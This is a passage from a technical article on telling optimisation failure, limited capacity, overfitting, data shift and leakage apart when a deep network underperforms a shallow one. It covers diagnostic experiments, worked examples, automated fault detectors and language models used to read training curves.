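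*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives an example with much more variation. A small network trained on only 12 images had a mean validation accuracy of 62.8% without dropout and 70.2% with it. The spreads over eight seeds were 7.0 and 8.0 points. If these are standard deviations and the results are roughly normal, a single run of each would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Single runs can therefore reverse a small difference, though they are unlikely to reverse a large one.

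Choosing settings by test error creates a more predictable bias. If every setting has a true error of 10% and the test set has 2,000 examples, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.67 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent measurements would be about 1.5 points too low on average, and the lowest of three about 0.6. A shallow network with 50 trials would therefore seem almost a point better than an equally good deep network with three. The real bias is usually smaller because different settings tend to misclassify many of the same examples.

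*Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile* (2026) used a separate test set to evaluate networks trained to predict extreme events in a simulated sandpile. The researchers trained with five seeds and chose each network's weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The mean test AUC was within 0.018 of the validation AUC, so this limited use of validation data had done little harm. A plot's label doesn't always show whether a set is untouched. Smith, for example, uses "test loss" and "validation loss" interchangeably for results on validation data.

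### Data shift and leakage

The gap also grows if the held-out data come from a different source. Let $E_P$ be the network's expected error on new examples from the training source and $E_Q$ its expected error on examples from the held-out source. Then, apart from sampling noise,

$$\text{measured gap}=(E_P-\text{training error})+(E_Q-E_P).$$

Only the first part can come from overfitting the training sample.

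Wu and Johnson's experiments show how large the second part can be. One trained network had an error of 23.4% on ordinary ImageNet validation images, 40.8% on images with altered contrast, and 64.4% on images with added random noise. The weights were the same in all three tests, so the network had not become more overfitted. When Wu and Johnson recalculated its batch-normalisation statistics from similarly altered images, the errors fell to 33.1% for contrast and 52.5% for noise.

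A shift can arise by accident. For example, when Keras sets aside 10% of the data for validation, it takes the last 10% without shuffling, so the validation set will differ from the training set if the examples are ordered by date or class. A second held-out set, drawn at random from the training source, lets an engineer measure the two parts of the gap separately. Measuring them for both the deep and the shallow network matters because a shift may harm one more than the other and reverse their ranking.

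Leakage usually narrows the gap. It occurs when information about the held-out examples reaches the network in training, most simply because some examples are in both sets. If a share $q$ of the held-out examples are exact duplicates of typical training examples, then

$$\text{measured held-out error}=q\times\text{training error}+(1-q)\times\text{error on new examples}.$$

When two networks have the same training error, duplicates shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. They can reverse it if the deep network fits the training set better, as in this invented example with 30% duplicates:

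| Network | Training error | Error on new examples | Measured held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 5% | 11% | 9.2% |
| Deep | 0% | 12% | 8.4% |

The deep network is worse on new examples but appears better because it has memorised the duplicates. Removing the duplicates and measuring again would correct the ranking.

Some leaks are harder to find because different examples share a clue to the answer, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A control run can help detect these leaks. If a network still predicts well after an engineer destroys the information it is supposed to use, it must be relying on something else. In the sandpile study, networks trained on shuffled images scored between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

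## A sequence of tests for finding the cause

An engineer who has comparable loss curves for a deep and a shallow network can first check whether the deep network has the higher training loss. If it does, the main possible causes are optimisation failure and limited capacity. If its training loss is equal or lower, overfitting becomes more likely.

Programming errors can look like any of these causes, so they are worth ruling out first. *Plumbline* (2026), which describes a checking system for language-model training at Amazon, reports 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, and concludes that a falling loss does not show that a run is correct. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent ones. A shallow network that trains well with the same program is a partial reference. It suggests that the data loading and the loss function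 are right, but the code that builds the extra layers may still contain a mistake.

### When the deep network fits the training set less well

Overfitting may be present as well, so the last column of the table gives the signs that it would add.

| Test | Optimisation failure | Limited capacity | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retune and train longer | Training loss falls | Training loss hardly changes | The gap grows as training loss falls |
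| Fit 100 examples | Training may stall even here | The network usually fits them | The network fits them easily |
| Start from the trained shallow network plus identity layers | Training loss ends lower than from random weights | The deep network may be too narrow to hold the copy | Training loss falls further while test loss rises |
| Change the optimiser or add shortcuts | Training loss falls | A new optimiser makes little difference | The gap grows as training loss falls |
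| Widen every layer | Training loss may fall | Training loss falls | The gap grows |

Retuning comes first because it is simple and sometimes almost fixes the problem, as lowering the learning rate did for the 56-layer plain network on CIFAR-10. If retuning and longer training change nothing, the result is inconclusive.

For the small-subset test, the engineer switches off dropout, augmentation and weight penalties, then trains on about 100 examples for several thousand steps. A network too small to fit 50,000 images can usually memorise 100, so failure points to the training procedure or a bug. Success rules out only severe faults, since the network may still train far too slowly on the full set. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 examples gives a rough idea of the dataset size at which the deep network starts to fall behind the shallow one.

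The identity-start test turns the copying argument into an experiment. In the notation of *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024), it replaces a layer $\psi(Wx)$ with two layers,

$$\psi\big(V\,\psi(Wx)\big),\qquad V=I\ \text{at the start},$$

where $\psi$ is the non-linear function. The test leaves $V$ free to change during training, as Chen and colleagues did, and has four steps:

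1. Train the shallow network, copy its weights into the deep one and set the added layers to the identity.
2. Before any further training, compare the outputs of the two networks in evaluation mode. They should agree apart from rounding errors.
3. Train the deep network from this start, beginning with a low learning rate, and save the weights with the lowest training loss.
4. Train the same deep network from random weights, for at least as many steps as the shallow network and its deep copy used together.

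If the outputs agree, the deep network can certainly represent the shallow one's solution. The result of the third step may raise the minimum shortfall further:

$$\text{shortfall}_{\text{random start}}\;\ge\;\text{train}_{\text{random start}}-\text{train}_{\text{identity start}}.$$

The randomly initialised network gets extra training steps because otherwise the copied network might do better simply from having trained for longer. The learning rate is low because a few large steps could destroy the copied solution.

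The test loss from an identity start is harder to interpret because starting weights can affect generalisation as well as fit, as unsupervised pretraining did on MNIST. If an identity start lowers test loss, that doesn't prove that optimisation failure caused all of the deep network's disadvantage.

If a new optimiser reaches a lower training loss on the same network, that is direct evidence of optimisation failure. An improvement from adding shortcut connections is weaker evidence, because they also change what the network can represent. The exception is when a new optimiser, or initialising the extra layers as identity mappings, has already shown that the original network could reach a lower training loss.

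Widening is more ambiguous still, because extra units can both add capacity and make training easier. A better-controlled test keeps the deep network's width and reduces its depth. Suppose an engineer compares an 8-layer network of width 256 with a 32-layer one and wants both to have the same number of weights. Leaving out the first and last matrices, the 8-layer network has

$$6\times(256^2+256)\approx395{,}000$$

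weights. The 32-layer network has 30 such matrices, so its width must be about 114, and it can't copy the wider network. If it has a higher training loss, the engineer should train a third network with 8 layers of width 114:

- If the third network fits as well as the wide one, the 32-layer network could have done so too, by copying it. The higher training loss is then due to optimisation failure.
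- If the third network fits as badly as the 32-layer one, narrow layers may explain the whole difference.

Copying can also be used to test a wider network. The wider network can start with two copies of a unit from the narrower one, each with its outgoing weights halved, so that a weight of 0.6 becomes two weights of 0.3. The copies need a little random noise, because identical units would receive identical gradients and stay identical. If the wider network then reaches a lower training loss than it does from random weights, training from random weights had not reached the lowest loss the network can achieve.

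### When the deep network fits as well or better

If the training losses are equal, the deep network has enough capacity for this training set. Optimisation may still have failed in the narrower sense that Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2006, where the lower layers are badly trained and the top layer memorises the answers.

| Test | Badly trained lower layers | Limited capacity | Overfitting |
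|---|---|---|---|
| Add training data | The disadvantage may remain | Training loss rises above the shallow network's | The deep network's gap shrinks towards the shallow one's |
| Strengthen regularisation | Test loss improves little | Training and test loss both rise | Training loss rises and test loss falls |
| Plant wrong labels | The top layers may reproduce them | The network reproduces few | The network reproduces more of them as test error rises |
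| Narrow the last hidden layer | Training loss rises, but better starting weights lower it again | Training loss rises from every start | Training loss may rise, but test loss falls |

Both networks need to be trained on the larger set for the same number of steps as before, so that the extra data doesn't also bring extra training. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives an example, although it varies network size, not depth alone. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together to match pictures with captions. With the largest image network, training loss on CC3M, which has about three million pairs, kept falling, but accuracy on ImageNet levelled off or fell after 20 epochs. On CC12M, which is about four times as large, both improved throughout. A smaller image network overfitted less on CC3M.

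More data and a smaller network therefore each had the effect expected from overfitting. But the captioned pictures and ImageNet come from different sources, so part of the fall in accuracy could be due to a growing mismatch between them.

The regularisation test also needs several strengths at each depth. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to choosing training settings, says that the best weight penalty typically depends on the size of the model. A strength that suits the shallow network might do nothing for the deep one, or prevent it from fitting the training data at all.

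An engineer can measure memorisation by planting wrong labels in the training set, but can't tell from this whether the lower layers are badly trained, since the top layers might reproduce the wrong labels either way. Narrowing the last hidden layer helps to distinguish well-trained lower layers from badly trained ones, provided the engineer doesn't stop training early.

### Treatments that affect both fit and generalisation

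You can't tell from a lower test loss alone which problem a treatment has fixed, because most treatments change both the training loss and the gap between training and test loss. A smaller learning rate may let the network reach a lower training loss. It may also slow training so much that the network never starts to overfit. Google uses this example to warn that anything that makes training worse can act as a regulariser.

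More data makes chance patterns less misleading, but it also gives the network more to fit, so training loss often rises. Batch normalisation and early stopping also affect both fit and generalisation.

To make the results easier to interpret, the engineer should record the change in training loss separately from the change in the gap between training and test loss, and should also apply each treatment to the shallow network. A treatment that lowers both networks' test losses by 0.05 leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it doesn't help explain why the deep network does worse.

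### A worked example

This invented example compares an 8-layer and a 32-layer network of equal width. The last two columns show how much of the deep network's extra test loss comes from the difference in training loss, and how much from the difference in the gap between training and test loss.

| Stage | 8 layers: train / test | 32 layers: train / test | Deficit | From training loss | From the gap |
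|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| After retuning | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| With twice the data | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

With the original settings, the deep network's gap between test and training loss is 0.25, slightly smaller than the shallow network's 0.30, so its worse test loss comes entirely from its higher training loss. Since the two networks have equal widths, an identity start would begin at a training loss of 0.20. This would prove that the original run ended at least 0.15 above the lowest training loss the deep network can reach.

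The engineer then gives each depth the same number of tuning trials. The shallow network's best result doesn't improve, but the deep network's training loss falls by 0.23, to 0.12. The original procedure had therefore missed a better fit, and by a wider margin than the comparison with the shallow network could prove.

Test loss improves by only 0.06, because the gap between the deep network's training and test loss has grown from 0.25 to 0.42. Its poor fit had previously kept that gap small. The deep network now fits the training set better than the shallow one but still does worse on new data, so overfitting is now the first thing to test for. The engineer should also compare test errors, because the deep network may just have become more confident in the same mistakes.

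Doubling the data halves the difference in the gap and removes the deficit. Neither architecture has changed, so this supports overfitting as the main remaining cause. The deep network's final advantage is only 0.01, so it would take several runs of each network to show that the deep one is better.

Suppose the engineer had tried dropout first, and it had raised the deep network's training loss from 0.35 to 0.38 and lowered its test loss from 0.60 to 0.57. The lower test loss would have seemed to confirm overfitting, even though the network would have fitted its training set even less well and retuning alone would have lowered the test loss further, to 0.54.

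### Published guides

Course slides from National Taiwan University also begin with training loss. If it is large, the possible causes are optimisation failure and limited capacity, which the slides call "model bias". If training loss is small but test loss is large, the possible causes are overfitting and a mismatch between the training and test data. In the slides' example, networks of one to four layers have training losses of 0.28k, 0.18k, 0.14k and 0.10k, but a five-layer network has a training loss of 0.34k. Unless its layers are narrower, the five-layer network could have matched the four-layer one, so its higher training loss is good evidence of optimisation failure.

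The slides advise students to train shallower networks first, and to diagnose an optimisation problem if deeper ones don't reach a lower training loss. This rule is slightly too strict, because a deeper network can train properly and still only match a shallow network whose loss is already close to zero.

A list of symptoms in slides from City University of Hong Kong (2026) attributes poor training and validation performance to a model that is "too simple". Another slide describes the plateaus and saddle points that make optimisation difficult, but the list does not include them as a cause. A student who followed the list might respond to a badly trained 32-layer network by adding more layers.

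Google's guide uses the number of hidden layers to show how to make a fair comparison. It calls the learning rate a "nuisance" setting, which the engineer must tune separately for each depth. If validation error starts to rise while the deepest network trains, the guide recommends trying more regularisation before choosing fewer layers. Runs that are still improving at the end may need more training steps, and a rising training loss usually indicates a bug.

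The guide compares depths by the trial with the best validation result at each one, which is a slightly different goal from finding a cause. It acknowledges that this favours trials with more regularisation, including settings that happen to train badly. The chosen deep network may therefore have a high training loss even though another trial at that depth fitted the data well. To look for optimisation failure, an engineer should also examine the trial with the lowest training loss at each depth.

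Another course, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Troubleshooting Deep Neural Networks*, recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity gradually, because it is hard to tell sources of error apart. This also produces a shallow network for comparison.

### Detectors trained on earlier runs

Several research groups have tried to automate parts of the diagnosis. In *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check*, Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise overfitting from the validation-loss curve alone. They hand-labelled 419 curves from small networks with one or two hidden layers, marking 44 as overfitting. They then tested their system, OverfitGuard, on 40 curves from published research, 29 of which showed overfitting.

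The best versions of OverfitGuard had an average F-score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of overfitting cases found. A simpler method, based on the correlation between training and validation loss, scored 0.86. OverfitGuard can also stop a training run. In one comparison, it stopped a median of 27 epochs after the best epoch, compared with 40 for ordinary early stopping, and the average accuracy was the same.

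The test was narrow because 38 of the 40 curves came from three papers on "robust overfitting", which occurs when networks train on images altered to cause misclassification. OverfitGuard doesn't use training loss, so it can't identify optimisation failure. It could also wrongly report overfitting when a network is only growing more confident in its predictions.

In *MD tree*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) took on the harder task of distinguishing an unsuitable optimiser setting from a model that is too small. They used residual networks with 1,690 combinations of model size, amount of data and batch size. For each network, they asked whether a better batch size alone or a larger model alone would lower validation error more.

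Their decision tree looks first at training error and then at properties of the loss surface around the trained weights:

- connectivity, which measures how well a path of low loss joins separately trained solutions;
- sharpness, which depends on how strongly the surface curves;
- similarity, which compares the outputs of trained networks.

In one case, two networks had validation errors of 28.0% and 24.2%, and both fitted their training sets badly. They had different faults, which could not be identified from the errors alone. The first had poor connectivity and needed a larger model, while the second had good connectivity and needed a different optimiser setting.

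MD tree learned from networks trained on correct labels, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on networks trained with 10% wrong labels. It correctly identified whether the optimiser or the model size was the bigger problem 74.1% of the time, about 18 percentage points more often than an ordinary decision tree that used only training and validation errors and losses. On the easier question of whether the batch size was too large or too small, MD tree was right 87.7% of the time.

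This is good evidence that final losses alone rarely distinguish optimisation failure from limited capacity. But MD tree covers only whether a larger model would help, so it cannot diagnose a deep network that does worse than a smaller, shallower one. Its labels are also based on the most effective remedy, which may not match the cause. For example, a larger model might lower validation error because it is easier to train.

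Other tools look for mistakes in the training program. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduced DEFault and reported accuracy and other scores above 0.89 for identifying the causes of faults in training settings. Jahan, who co-wrote that paper, later tested such tools on programs that had not been used to develop them in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026). Jahan planted faults in 38 real programs and collected 5,542 records of their training.

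In the main test, a simple classifier had to choose among four kinds of fault after five epochs. It was right 46.9% of the time when it had learned from other runs of the same programs, but only 27.9% of the time on new programs, where guessing would give 25%. With DEFault's features and original type of classifier, accuracy fell from above 65% to 32%. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the programs. Using the same measurements, Jahan could identify which of the 38 programs had produced a given record in 62% of cases.

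Tools with fixed rules did not solve the problem. AutoTrainer's rules fired on 94.2% of the records and DeepDiagnosis's rules fired on all of them, whatever the fault.

Whole curves contain more information than final values. In *Deep4ge* (2026), a fault detector scored 0.150 using only the last epoch and 0.227 using every epoch, which is still low on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

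### Language models that read training curves

In *Interactive Training* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini read a network's recent training and validation losses and could double, halve or keep the learning rate. The experimenters deliberately set the initial rate far too high, and o4-mini lowered it in time for training to recover. This repaired an optimisation failure, but the fault was obvious and o4-mini controlled the one setting that could fix it.

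In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) trained a small language model on 2,000 short stories so that it would overfit. They gave GPT-5.4 more settings to adjust: the learning rate, dropout, the penalty on the weights and the importance of a side task. The table gives the average final validation loss over three runs.

| Training data and control | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 stories, fixed settings | 1.971 |
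| 2,000 stories, GPT-5.4 in control | 0.900 |
| 20,000 stories, fixed settings | 0.663 |

With fixed settings on the small set, the average training loss fell to 0.118, so the original fault was overfitting. GPT-5.4 made only nine changes in response to 57 requests. It strengthened the regularisation and changed the learning rate in the same runs, so the experiment doesn't show which helped most. Rao and Advani acknowledge that early stopping could also have reduced the damage. They tested only failures they had induced.

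Misreading the measurements is another risk. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses reinforcement-learning runs from plots of their curves and proposes new settings. To reduce misinterpretations, the agent also receives human-written descriptions of the specialised measurements.

The largest test, in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 682 real training runs. It gave 11 language models the first 20% of each run, along with its settings and code, and had them predict the rest. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that didn't use the settings or code. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best scores were 0.43 for a language model and 0.13 for a curve-fitting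 method.

In a second task, which was closer to diagnosis, the models had to match two completed curves to two sets of training settings. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time, but three of the nine tested did no better than guessing.

Language models were much worse at warning of failure. Shortly before a run failed, the best two ranked it as riskier than a healthy run 73% of the time. At a rate of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it was a simple threshold on the same measurement that had defined many of them.

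Zhao and colleagues also found that file access, a programming environment and literature search did little to improve the forecasts. Supplying complete curves from three related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39% for one of the strongest models. They did not test whether a language model can separate overfitting from optimisation failure in a deep network, but a shallow network's curves would be natural to supply for that task.
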